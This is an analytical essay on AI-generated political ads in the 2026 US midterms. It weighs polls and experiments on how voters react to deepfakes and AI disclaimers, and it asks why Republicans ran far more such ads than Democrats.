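Wilson suspected that candidates in general were keeping quiet about AI because voters disliked it. "So you're just not going to see people bragging about it," he said. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) supports him. It examined text and images in websites, emails and posts on X from 12,977 US candidates between 2023 and 2025, and found that detectable AI content increased and that the campaigns using it often didn't disclose it. A campaign's claim to avoid AI is therefore weak evidence that it actually avoids it.

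The same study found that challengers' campaigns produced more AI content than incumbents'. If that was still true in 2026, it should have reduced the Republican lead, because Republicans held more seats in Congress.

### Using Republican AI ads against Republicans

When Collins released a deepfake attacking Ossoff in November 2025, Ossoff's campaign responded by questioning Collins's honesty. It called the deepfake an act of deception and said, "Georgians don't take well to people who lie to them." Talarico took the same approach in his October reply ads, and New York Democrats asked election officials to investigate one of Blakeman's AI ads.

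Democrats didn't make the honesty argument consistently. In April, Weigel wrote that they had stopped complaining about the Republican Senate committee's AI videos, but by late October the Washington Post was describing the argument as the party's general approach.

The strategy gave Democrats another reason to avoid AI, since a party that makes fake videos can't easily attack its opponents for doing so. It also makes their statements of principle harder to judge. Once avoiding AI is a selling point, a campaign has reason to say it did so out of honesty, even if it was afraid of how voters would react or slow to learn the tools.

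There is some evidence that the principle was sincere. Democrats introduced the only successful proposals to restrict AI in political messaging, according to Weigel, and Democratic consultants were much more likely than Republican ones to want further regulation. But Democrats also had a partisan reason to support regulation, since it would have limited a tool that Republicans used more.

Democrats made a separate attempt to benefit from distrust of AI shortly before the election. *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* (Curi, 2026) reported on 29 October that Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, planned to spend $4 million on ads against four House Republicans: Derrick Van Orden in Wisconsin, Juan Ciscomani in Arizona, Rob Bresnahan in Pennsylvania and Tom Barrett in Michigan.

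These ads were about AI policy and attacked the four for voting in May 2025 for a budget bill that would have blocked state regulation of AI for ten years. The Senate later removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. The May vote was weaker evidence of the members' views on AI than the ads implied, because the members were voting on a whole budget.

Tomorrow Together based the campaign on polls it had commissioned from Workbench Strategy. Voters in the four districts trusted Democrats more than Republicans to hold AI executives accountable, by margins of seven to ten points. Majorities also said candidates' positions on AI mattered to their vote. A group planning such ads has an interest in publishing encouraging results, and people often tell pollsters that an issue matters but don't change their vote because of it.

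The purchase also came only five days before the election. It averaged $1 million per district and made up less than a tenth of a percent of the $5.11 billion that Democrats spent on ads during the cycle. Democrats were using a small part of their advertising budget to test whether distrust of AI could win votes.

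## What polls show about voters' views of AI and of AI ads

Travis Ridout attributed the gap between the parties to their voters. He told Rogelberg that campaigns are slow to adopt new technology, partly because they worry about how their party's base will react. He thought Republican voters were more likely to respond neutrally or favourably to AI ads because Republican leaders such as Donald Trump had loudly supported building AI infrastructure.

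Polls can show whether Republicans like AI more than Democrats do. But a voter can enjoy using a chatbot and still hate a fake video of a candidate, so views of AI in general are only indirect evidence about a backlash against AI ads. Views of data centers are even less direct evidence. Only questions about AI in campaigns bear directly on how voters might react to an AI ad.

### AI in general

In 2025, almost identical shares of Democrats and Republicans said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, according to a survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). Respondents could also answer that they were more excited than concerned, or equally both.

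Three polling organisations asked broader questions in 2026. YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) asked whether AI's effects on society would be positive or negative. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked mostly the same people twice about AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years. Siena University and The New York Times asked whether AI was mostly good, mostly bad or neither, in a poll that FiftyPlusOne cites.

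| Poll | Date and sample | Negative answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 2025, 5,023 adults | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% |
| YouGov | January 2026, 1,133 adult citizens | Negative effects on society | 48% | 45% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026, 1,330 adults | Negative impact on the US | 45% | 38% |
| Siena/New York Times | May 2026, registered voters | Mostly bad | 42% | 27% |
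| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026, 1,320 adults | Negative impact on the US | 41% | 36% |

Democrats were more negative in every poll, but only the Siena poll found a large difference. The two gaps Annenberg found, of seven and five points, are within the margin of error for a difference between groups of that size.

The Siena poll is also the best evidence for Ridout's claim, which was only that Republicans were more likely to be neutral or favourable. In it, 73 percent of Republicans gave an answer other than "mostly bad", compared with 58 percent of Democrats.

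The parties differed more about jobs. In the summer Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 66 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans expected AI to harm employment. In the spring, 35 percent of Democrats and 21 percent of Republicans worried that they could lose their own job or some of their hours because of AI. This gives some support to the idea that Democratic campaigns avoided AI ads because they were concerned about jobs. Experience with AI doesn't seem to explain the difference, since about a fifth of each party had not used it in the past month.

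Earlier polls fit poorly with Ridout's explanation. Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats from 2021 until at least 2023, when about 59 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center. The Republican National Committee released its AI ad about Joe Biden in April 2023, so Republicans started making AI ads when their own voters were the more wary of the technology.

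Opinion has since become more consistent with Ridout's argument. The Washington Times (2026) reported a Harris poll in which 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies about equally in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats had almost no favourable view of them.

Trump's return to office may explain part of this. In March 2025, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes the Democrats' greater doubt as a reversal. Voters who judge AI policy partly by who is president may well take other cues about AI from him.

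### Data centers

The infrastructure that Trump promoted consists largely of data centers, and most Republicans didn't want one nearby. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 percent of people surveyed from 2 to 18 March 2026 opposed building AI data centers in their local area. Opposition was 75 percent among Democrats and 63 percent among Republicans.

The 12-point difference between the parties' voters on data centers is small compared with the difference in advertising. Thirty-seven percent of Republicans and 25 percent of Democrats did not oppose data centers. If the share of ad money each party put into AI ads had been proportional to those figures, the Republican share would have been about 1.5 times the Democratic share. It was actually about eight times the Democratic share.

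Other polls found somewhat wider gaps. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026) covers a July poll by Politico and Public First, which asked people about data centers within three miles of their homes and compared voters' answers by their 2024 presidential vote.

| Poll | Date | Democrats opposed | Republicans opposed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2026 | 75% | 63% | 12 points |
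| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | 57% | 39% | 18 points |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | 69% | 54% | 15 points |
| Politico/Public First | July 2026 | 53% (Harris voters) | 33% (Trump voters) | 20 points |

Some of the variation probably comes from the answer choices. The Annenberg surveys let people choose "neither", and more Republicans than Democrats did. In the Gallup survey, Democrats were also more likely to be *strongly* opposed, by 56 percent to 39 percent. A campaign worried about angry emails might care more about that 17-point gap than the 12-point one.

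Republican opposition to AI data centers rose by 15 points between the two Annenberg surveys, slightly more than Democratic opposition did. Republican sponsors were using far more AI in their ads that summer, as this opposition grew.

However, people can oppose a data center for reasons unrelated to ads. When Gallup asked opponents in April why they were opposed, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and about a fifth mentioned local quality of life. Only some of the remaining answers were concerns about AI itself.

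### AI in campaigns

In a February 2026 survey of 2,509 adults, 83 percent of Democrats and 85 percent of Republicans supported a proposal to ban campaigns and PACs from putting deepfakes in their ads. The Program for Public Consultation, a University of Maryland group that informs people about policy proposals before asking for their views, conducted the survey and reported the results in *Common Ground 2026* (2026).

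The program repeated the question in May and June with 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts. Across these states and districts, support for banning deepfakes in campaign ads ranged from 71 to 93 percent among Democrats and from 76 to 90 percent among Republicans.

In its January survey, YouGov also asked whether public AI tools should be allowed to generate realistic images of public figures. The parties again barely differed, with 65 percent of Democrats and 67 percent of Republicans opposed. Opposition differed modestly by 2024 vote, at 67 percent among Harris voters and 60 percent among Trump voters.

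By October, voters had seen many more of these ads. *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a survey of 1,568 likely voters for the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants. Ninety-five percent considered it unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said, and 93 percent did even if the video carried a disclaimer.

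With agreement that broad, answers could not have differed much by party. Even if Republicans were 40 percent of the sample and everyone who didn't call the video unacceptable was a Republican, about 87 percent of Republicans would still have called it unacceptable.

Voters also disliked milder uses. In the same survey, 84 percent rejected an AI voice that sounded like the campaign's own candidate, and 51 percent rejected undisclosed AI help with fundraising emails and texts. These questions don't cover AI-generated images such as a handshake or sunrise, to which Republicans may object less than Democrats. Views on such images matter because only about half the ads on Wesleyan's October list showed AI versions of real politicians.

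The parties did differ on regulating AI. In the summer Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little. This fits the suggestion that Democratic candidates risked looking hypocritical if they used AI, because their voters were more eager to restrain it.

But most Republicans also wanted more regulation, and Republican candidates still ran AI ads. In Georgia, two-thirds of Republicans and nearly four in five Democrats wanted the government to do more to regulate AI, according to an Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) poll. The newspaper singled out Greg Dolezal, a state senator in the Republican primary for lieutenant governor, for using AI to inflame cultural anxieties.

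### Whether the difference in opinion is large enough

Even in the Siena poll, the most favourable one for Ridout, Republicans were only about 1.6 times as likely as Democrats to call AI mostly good. But Republicans made nearly seven times as many of the AI ads on Wesleyan's October list as Democrats did.

A small difference in opinion can produce a large difference in behaviour, because a campaign either uses AI in an ad or doesn't. Suppose every campaign used AI unless more than 35 percent of its own party's voters considered it mostly bad. By the Siena figures, every Republican campaign would use AI and no Democratic campaign would. Real campaigns would have different cut-offs, but the effect would still be strong if most fell between 27 and 42 percent.

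This defence of Ridout's explanation has two problems. It works only if campaigns judged the risk by voters' views of AI in general, because there was no party gap on deepfakes for a cut-off to magnify. It also implies that Republican professionals saw much less danger than Democratic ones, but in Anchor Change's survey they were only slightly less worried about a backlash.

Republican and Democratic voters did not move further apart in their views of AI during 2026, and there was no sign that Republican voters were warming to AI as their party's AI ads multiplied. The gap between the parties' voters in the share expecting AI to have a negative impact was seven points in the first Annenberg survey and five in the second, a change well within the margin of error. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that 52 percent of all adults were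 more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, compared with 50 percent a year earlier.

Another difficulty is that both parties need many of the same independents in general elections. In an April poll of 1,001 registered voters (Fox News, 2026), 64 percent of independents had an unfavourable view of AI, slightly more than the 61 percent of Democrats. Tolerance of AI among Republican voters would have protected the party's candidates most in primaries, but the Republican share of AI ads was higher in the autumn than in May.

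### Excusing one's own side

Republican voters may have tolerated Republican AI videos more than AI in general. In October 2025, YouGov (2025) showed 1,091 adult citizens three AI videos that Trump had posted and asked whether they approved of him posting them.

| Video | Democrats who disapproved | Republicans who disapproved | Republicans who approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump dropping sewage on protesters from a fighter jet | 96% | 43% | 42% |
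| Barack Obama being arrested and imprisoned | 95% | 38% | 48% |
| Gaza with a golden statue of Trump | 93% | 35% | 45% |

Differences this large could explain the gap in advertising. More Republicans approved than disapproved of the Obama video, which is the closest to an attack ad because it shows a real opponent in an invented scene. Four months later, 85 percent of Republicans in the Maryland program's survey wanted to ban deepfakes from campaign ads. The two surveys had different samples, and some people may not have considered an obvious fantasy a deepfake. But many Republicans may have opposed deepfakes in general and made an exception for Trump's.

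Ridout's explanation is more convincing in this form because it doesn't require Republicans to like the technology. But it is incomplete because YouGov didn't test how Democrats would react to a Democratic video, such as Gavin Newsom's video of Trump and his officials crying in handcuffs. If Democratic voters would have excused such a video just as readily, their party had no more to fear from its base than Republicans did. Independents were less forgiving than Republicans, with 71 to 73 percent disapproving of each Trump video.

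### Disapproval and votes

Voters who dislike an AI ad may still vote for its sponsor. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) came closest to measuring whether using AI loses a candidate votes. In May, Verasight asked 1,000 adults how they would react to learning that a campaign had used AI to write websites, advertising materials and scripts for canvassers. About 45 percent said they would be less likely to support the candidate, 11 percent said more likely, and 44 percent said it would make no difference.

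The question was about writing, so it may understate the reaction to a deepfake. In other ways it probably overstates the damage. Some of the 45 percent would never have voted for the candidate, so their disapproval loses the candidate no votes. Respondents also had nothing to weigh against the use of AI, whereas a Republican who withholds a vote from Paxton over a deepfake helps to elect a Democrat.

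Voters also have other concerns. In a survey of 1,036 adults in July and August, AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) found that 60 percent followed information about inflation and the cost of living extremely or very closely, while 64 percent had tuned out news about government and politics because of fatigue or overload. People who tune out political news are unlikely to read fact-checks of AI ads.

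Voters can't punish a use of AI that they don't notice. In a Scripps News/Talker Research poll, 43 percent of voters said that AI ads had fooled them during the campaign (Rafferty, 2026, *43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign*). That figure includes only voters who believed they had been fooled, so it misses those who still thought a fake was real.

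## What experiments show about how voters react to AI ads

People who tell a pollster that a campaign's use of AI would put them off a candidate are predicting their own behaviour, and they may be wrong. Randomized experiments don't depend on such predictions. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, show or tell each group something different, and then compare the groups' opinions.

An AI attack ad can hurt both the opponent it targets and its sponsor, and an AI disclaimer could change either effect. In the experiments, deepfakes hurt their targets about as much as conventional attacks did, and disclaimers lowered trust in the sponsor among viewers who noticed them. There is no good evidence that Democratic voters punish AI use more than Republican voters do.

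### Harm to the target

In fall 2020, researchers ran two survey experiments on deepfakes with a nationally representative sample of 5,724 people. *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, a summary from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that deepfakes worsened people's views of the politician shown. Other fake news and negative campaign ads made with decades-old technology had a similar effect. Lucas, one of the researchers, said there was "little evidence that deepfake videos have a unique ability to fool voters".

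People were also more likely to doubt a scandal if it made their own party look bad. Much of the drop in a Democrat's rating after a deepfake might therefore come from Republicans, few of whom would have voted for that Democrat anyway. If so, the average drop overstates the loss of votes.

Deepfakes were cruder in 2020, so those of 2026 may have fooled more people. But an ad can do harm without fooling anyone. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that an ad's emotional impact can persist even when voters recognise it as synthetic. *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (2025) also concludes that deepfakes lower opinions of the politicians they show in a bad light, and adds that a sponsor could increase the damage by tailoring deepfakes to different voters.

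Political strategists and experts told Reuters in the spring that the 2026 ads appeared to be effective. In support, the Reuters report, which The Express Tribune carried, cites a 2025 study in which people struggled to identify deepfakes and the fakes affected their opinions. The study is evidence of harm to targets, but it doesn't show whether the sponsors also lost support or whether anyone changed their vote.

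### AI disclaimers and trust in the sponsor

In 2024, Scott Brennen and his team at New York University's Center on Technology Policy tested the AI disclaimers that Michigan and Florida require. More than 1,000 people took part, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*, which relays a Washington Post report. Each watched two ads for fictional candidates in county commission races. The ads carried Michigan's disclaimer, Florida's or none. They appeared to come from a Republican, a Democrat or a candidate with no clear party.

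Brennen said in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) that disclaimers hurt the candidates whose ads carried them, but that the effects were "pretty small", partly because many viewers didn't notice the disclaimers.

When attack ads had no disclaimer, viewers rated the attacker and the target about equally. A disclaimer significantly lowered the attacker's rating but didn't change the target's, so it didn't undo any of the damage to the target.

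The disclaimer's wording also mattered. Florida's mentions "generative artificial intelligence". Michigan's says that someone has "manipulated" the video and that it shows "speech or conduct that did not occur", but doesn't mention AI. Most people who saw the Michigan version assumed ordinary video editing. Any penalty it produced was therefore mainly for manipulation, and a campaign that doctored a video without AI might have faced the same penalty.

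Viewers lowered their ratings of candidates from their own party and candidates with no party, but not necessarily those from the other party. Brennen's team had predicted the opposite. He suspected that people already rated the other party's candidates too low for the ratings to drop much further. He also thought the pattern made disclaimers more damaging to candidates than their small effects suggest, because ads do more to get supporters to vote and donate than to change people's votes.

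This is the best experimental evidence that AI ads could upset a party's own base. But Brennen described a difference between a viewer's own party and the other party, so Republican sponsors had as much reason to worry as Democratic ones.

The AAPC Foundation, an arm of the consultants' association, ran a similar test with a mock mayoral ad in which a candidate promoted himself and criticised his opponent. One version contained no AI material, and the other used the same script with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions. Different people watched each version, with or without the sentence "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and recorded their reactions moment by moment.

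According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, approval dropped sharply as soon as viewers saw an AI disclaimer. The disclaimer reduced trust even when the ad contained no AI material. It also made viewers pay more attention and judge the ad more critically. Disclaimers in large type measurably reduced trust, but many people missed those in small type. Viewers who were more familiar with technology were less likely to lose trust.

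The AAPC has an interest in this result because its members make the ads that would carry the disclaimers. Its *Meaningful Disclosure Framework* cites the research to argue against making campaigns disclose every use of AI. The Campaigns & Elections article gives no sample size and doesn't quantify the drop. But the NYU team, which doesn't make campaign ads, found an effect in the same direction.

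Both experiments suggest that a sponsor can avoid most of the penalty by making the disclaimer hard to see. The label on the Republican Senate committee's deepfake of James Talarico, for example, was faint.

A disclaimer that lowers trust in a sponsor may still leave the message as persuasive as before. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested whether an AI label weakens a message, using 1,601 Americans who read messages about public policies. They told some readers that AI had written the message, told others that a human had, and gave the rest no information about the author. Nearly 95 percent of those told that AI was the author believed the label. Yet persuasion differed by only 0.11 points between the AI label and no label, with a confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The messages were written policy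 arguments, so the result may not hold for a fake video of a candidate.

### Learning about AI use without seeing the ad

Voters can also find out from the news or from an opponent that a campaign used AI. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, tested whether such information hurts a party. In June 2024 they recruited 1,489 Democrats, 1,485 Republicans and 1,477 independents. Within each group, some read about deceptive AI use by Democratic candidates, some about the same behaviour by Republican candidates, and the rest read nothing.

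Democrats and Republicans both saw their own party's deceptive use of AI as a violation of campaign norms, but didn't rate the party significantly lower for it. Independents didn't lower their ratings of either party. Equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out a sizeable effect, also showed no substantial change in any group.

This is strong evidence against a large penalty for a whole party. It is weaker evidence about individual candidates, because the participants rated parties. A Republican might think less of Ken Paxton after seeing his Genesis ad without thinking less of Republicans in general. The participants also read short descriptions, which probably provoke less feeling than a video.

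These limits may explain why NYU found a penalty and Jungherr and colleagues did not. NYU's participants knew nothing else about the invented candidates, so a disclaimer could make up much of their impression. People have known the two parties for years, so one more fact is unlikely to change their minds. Voters know most Senate candidates better than the invented ones but less well than the parties. A long-serving state attorney general like Paxton is probably closer to the parties in this respect than to an unknown candidate for county commissioner.

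Deceptive AI use did affect what people wanted the government to do. In another of the team's experiments, with 1,985 people, 38 percent of those who read about AI deception in campaigns supported a complete stop to AI development, compared with 29 percent of the control group. In the experiment that separated the parties, Republicans started out more supportive of a stop than Democrats, at 39 percent to 28 percent. Democrats became more supportive whichever party had used AI deceptively, but they did not turn against their own party.

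A later experiment did find a clear penalty for using AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, surveyed 1,800 people in the United States in March 2026 and another 1,800 in Britain. Each person named an issue that mattered to them and read about a campaign that wanted to discuss it. The descriptions varied in whether the voter would talk to a human or an AI chatbot and whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade.

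The table shows the US results on seven-point scales, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Effect of using AI instead of a human | Effect of trying to persuade instead of inform |
|---|---|---|
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 (0.43 to 0.68) | +0.38 (0.26 to 0.50) |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 (0.23 to 0.54) | +0.42 (0.26 to 0.58) |
| Acceptability of the contact | −0.58 (−0.72 to −0.45) | −0.50 (−0.63 to −0.37) |
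| Feeling that it threatens one's freedom | +0.19 (0.04 to 0.34) | +0.87 (0.72 to 1.02) |
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 (−0.17 to 0.21) | −0.18 (−0.37 to 0.01) |

Using AI damaged the organisation's reputation by about 0.4 standard deviations, more than openly trying to change people's minds did. The British results were similar. People disapproved of the chatbot but were just as willing to talk to it as to a human.

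The 0.55 figure may not apply directly to ads, for two reasons. A chatbot replaces a conversation with a person, while an AI ad replaces another video. The experiment also always told participants that the campaign disagreed with them on an issue they considered important, so many of them might never have supported it anyway.

Hiding the use of AI can hurt a source's credibility more than disclosing it. In an experiment by Long and colleagues, participants read four public health messages on subjects such as strep throat and hearing loss. Some learned at the start that AI had generated the messages, and others found out later that the source had not told them. Both groups found the source less credible than people who heard nothing about AI, and the drop was larger among those who found out later. A health organisation has more trust to lose than most politicians, but campaigns have opponents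 who are eager to expose them, so a sponsor that leaves out a disclaimer may only be delaying the loss of credibility.

### AI ads that carry no disclaimer

An AI ad can also be less effective because it is a worse ad. The polling firm Ipsos and two Syracuse University professors showed 3,000 US consumers ten human-made brand ads and ten AI versions based on the same creative briefs. The AI versions scored 14 percent lower on short-term effectiveness and 17 percent lower on long-term brand value (Greenwood 2026, *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds*). Only a quarter of viewers could identify an AI ad with some confidence, so the weaker response was probably due mostly to the ads themselves and not to a dislike of AI. Most participants said that learning an ad was AI-generated didn't affect their opinion of the brand.

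A 14 percent loss in effect would cost a campaign far more than AI saves on production. If an ad's effect rises in proportion to its airtime, the AI version would need about 16 percent more airtime to match a filmed one (1 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.16). For the average AI ad in Wesleyan's October count, the extra airtime would cost roughly $100,000.

But brand ads are an imperfect guide to political ads. The AI versions did best when the message was direct, with a clear problem and solution, and most attack ads are direct. Many Republican deepfakes also had no filmed equivalent to compare them with.

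Higher Ground Labs, which invests in technology for progressive campaigns, got more encouraging results when it tested political ads. Teams with the expertise to use AI well made ads as persuasive as those from all-human teams, according to the AAPC. Its investments mean Higher Ground Labs benefits from such a result, but Democrats still had evidence from their own side that AI didn't have to make an ad weaker.

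### How an attack ad can pay despite a penalty

A sponsor can lose votes by running an attack ad and still come out ahead if its opponent loses more. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 voters see an AI ad in which candidate A attacks candidate B, and 500 of them supported each candidate beforehand.

The ad puts off 30 of B's supporters, of whom 10 switch to A and 20 stay home. It disgusts 25 of A's supporters, of whom 5 switch to B and 20 stay home. A ends up with 500 − 25 + 10 = 485 votes and B with 500 − 30 + 5 = 475, so A now leads by 10 despite losing 15 votes.

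Adding a prominent AI disclaimer could lead another 10 of A's supporters to stay home without changing B's vote total, in line with NYU's result for attack ads. A would then fall to 475 votes, and the race would be tied again.

A campaign also has to compare the AI ad with the conventional attack ad it could have run instead. In the 2020 experiments, conventional attacks hurt their targets about as much as deepfakes did. Suppose a conventional ad puts off the same 30 supporters of B but only 15 supporters of A. Of those 15, 5 again switch to B and 10 stay home.

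| What A does | A's votes | B's votes | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs no ad | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Runs an AI attack ad | 485 | 475 | 10 |
| Runs the AI ad with a prominent disclaimer | 475 | 475 | 0 |
| Runs a conventional attack ad | 495 | 475 | 20 |

In this example, the AI ad is better than no ad but worse than the conventional one, so both parties' choices could have been reasonable. A campaign with good footage of its opponent would do better to use it, but a campaign with only a damaging quote in print might gain from a deepfake despite the penalty. A county party that couldn't afford a film crew would also be choosing between an AI ad and no ad.

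### Whether the results support the Democrats' fear

Using AI can hurt a sponsor's image, at least under some conditions. Viewers who notice a disclaimer trust the sponsor less, and people who hear that a campaign uses an AI chatbot think less of the organisation behind it. These findings give some support to a Democratic strategist's worry about such a penalty. But they do not show that sponsors lose votes, and the most direct test of party favourability found no penalty.

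The experiments don't support the idea that Democrats had much more to lose than Republicans. In the chatbot experiment, the penalty for the organisation grew by 0.13 points for each additional point of worry about the risks of AI, measured on a seven-point scale. If Democratic voters' penalty were twice that of Republican voters, and the average across two equally large groups were 0.55, the penalties would be about 0.73 and 0.37. As a rough estimate, Democrats would have to be nearly three points more worried about AI to produce that difference. That is more than two standard deviations, and far larger than any gap found in polls of the two parties' voters.

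That calculation assumes that the parties' voters differ only in how much they worry about AI. Democratic voters might be stricter for another reason, such as a belief that their party should set an example. Stricter voters should think less of their party when told that its candidates used AI deceptively, but Democrats didn't when Jungherr and colleagues told them this.

The effect of disclaimers also makes the fear a poor explanation for avoiding subtle AI images. Most AI ads on Wesleyan's list carried no disclaimer, and without one, viewers would probably not have noticed that a handshake was AI-generated.

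If campaigns expected disclaimers to reduce their support, they would likely use less AI in states that regulate it. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* found that candidates in those states used modestly less in federal races between 2023 and 2025, but not in state and municipal races. This is consistent with fear of disclaimers having a small effect on campaigns, but the evidence is weak because the states differ in many ways besides their laws.

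Democratic campaigners could still have believed that their voters would punish AI use. That belief could have deterred them even if it was exaggerated, and few strategists would have wanted to risk a candidate's chances to test it.

### From one viewing to a whole campaign

Survey experiments measure how people respond immediately after paying attention to something once. In the chatbot experiment, participants had to stay on the description page for at least ten seconds. In a real campaign, many voters are looking at their phones when the ad comes on, and they may not vote for another month. Both the harm to the target and the penalty for the sponsor could fade in that time, and nobody has shown which lasts longer.

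Repetition could make a disclaimer more effective than experiments suggest. Suppose a viewer has an independent 20 percent chance of noticing a small disclaimer each time the ad runs. After ten viewings, 89 percent of viewers would have noticed it at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). The true figure would be lower, because people who miss a disclaimer once are likely to miss it again. Viewers may also get used to disclaimers and stop reacting to them.

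Opponents and journalists can increase the penalty too. The invented candidates in NYU's experiment didn't answer the attacks, but a real target can, as Talarico did. People who missed the disclaimer in Paxton's ad could have learned from Talarico's reply that the ad was made with AI.

Voters in a Senate race also know much more about the candidates and weigh other issues, so the penalty should be smaller there than in an experiment where participants rate a fictional county commissioner. The penalty should matter most in a primary, where voters can reject the ad's sponsor and still vote for their own party.

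A more realistic experiment would use real candidates from both parties. It would compare an AI attack ad with a conventional one that makes the same accusation, show some viewers the target's reply, and ask everyone a week later how they planned to vote. With enough Democrats and Republicans in each group, it could also test directly whether a Democratic candidate loses more support than a Republican for running the same ad.

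## What the election results can and cannot show

James Talarico, the target of the campaign's best-documented AI ads, won the Texas Senate race on 3 November. He is the first Democrat elected to the Senate from Texas since 1988 (Cobler 2026, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*). No Democrat had won a statewide race there since 1994 (Elliott 2026, *Talarico Wins Texas Senate Race, AP Calls*).

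Democrats also won control of the Senate. News From The States' *Democrats score control of US Senate in stunning midterm victory* (2026) called the result an upset. CBS News reported that Democrats had regained control of Congress, and its *Where Democrats won big in the 2026 midterms* lists Georgia, Michigan and South Carolina among the other states where they won pivotal races.

Republicans had also used AI against Democrats in Georgia and Michigan. In Georgia, Mike Collins used a deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff. In Michigan, according to *The brutal 2026 attack ads even rivals had to respect* (Kight, 2026), a Republican-aligned super PAC fabricated a family photo of Abdul El-Sayed and showed him playing a game with cards that referred to 9/11 and "Death to America".

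Republicans, who ran most of the AI ads, did badly on election night. NPR judged in late November that AI ads had not swayed voters. That may well be right, but the results alone can't establish it, because Republicans could have lost these races whether their AI ads gained them a few votes, lost them a few or had no effect.

### Other reasons for the Texas result

PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) attributes the Senate victory to voters' frustration with Donald Trump. That frustration would have hurt Republican candidates whatever ads they ran.

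The Texas result also had local explanations. Radcliffe (2026), in *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough*, wrote that Talarico appealed to some moderate and college-educated Republicans who were uneasy about Paxton's scandals. She also reported Democrats' argument that population growth, greater diversity and an influx of graduates were reducing the Republican advantage over time.

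The 2018 Senate race in Texas is a useful comparison because it also took place in a midterm year with Trump in the White House. Democrat Beto O'Rourke lost to Ted Cruz by 2.6 percentage points, years before campaigns had generative AI. A Democrat in 2026 had to improve on O'Rourke's margin by only about three points to win, and running against Paxton instead of Cruz might have been enough to make up that difference.

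Whether ads could have changed the outcome also depends on Talarico's final margin. A one-point ad effect could decide a race with a half-point margin but not one with a ten-point margin. Radcliffe's figure of 60 percent of the vote for Talarico is from election night and is not final.

Radcliffe considered Talarico's faith central to his success. Paxton had tried to turn that faith against him with an AI ad that showed Talarico rewriting Genesis. The election result can't show whether the ad worked. It may have failed, or even reminded churchgoers that Talarico was a seminarian, but it may also have persuaded some of them, in which case he would have won by more without it.

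Texans were also seeing plenty of Democratic advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project found that federal general-election ads discussed government ethics more in 2026 than in any cycle since at least 2012, and pro-Democratic ads were much more likely to raise the subject. It was an obvious theme to use against Paxton. Talarico had also answered the AI ads on television, so the vote reflects both the ads and his reply.

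### Why losing doesn't mean the ads failed

A sponsor's defeat does not prove that its AI ads failed, because by that reasoning most campaign advertising would count as a failure. Paxton's side outspent Talarico's by about 2.7 to 1 in the two weeks to 11 October and still lost.

The pattern was common in that year's Senate primaries. Axios' *In 2026, money doesn't always matter* (2026) compared what each side spent on advertising in three Democratic contests:

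| Democratic Senate primary | Loser's side spent | Winner's side spent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | $52 million (Haley Stevens) | $5.2 million (Abdul El-Sayed) | 48.5% to 47.5% |
| Minnesota | $13.8 million (Angie Craig) | $3.3 million (Peggy Flanagan) | Flanagan by 20 points |
| Illinois | $21.8 million (Raja Krishnamoorthi) | $12.4 million (Juliana Stratton) | 40% to 33% |

The losers also had the bigger advertising budgets in the three most competitive Republican Senate primaries. These results don't show that advertising loses votes, because weaker candidates may need to spend more, and Stevens might have lost by far more than one point without her $52 million.

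Paxton's record is just as hard to interpret, because his two races would support opposite conclusions about whether AI ads work. He ran them against John Cornyn and won the nomination in May, then ran them against Talarico and lost in November.

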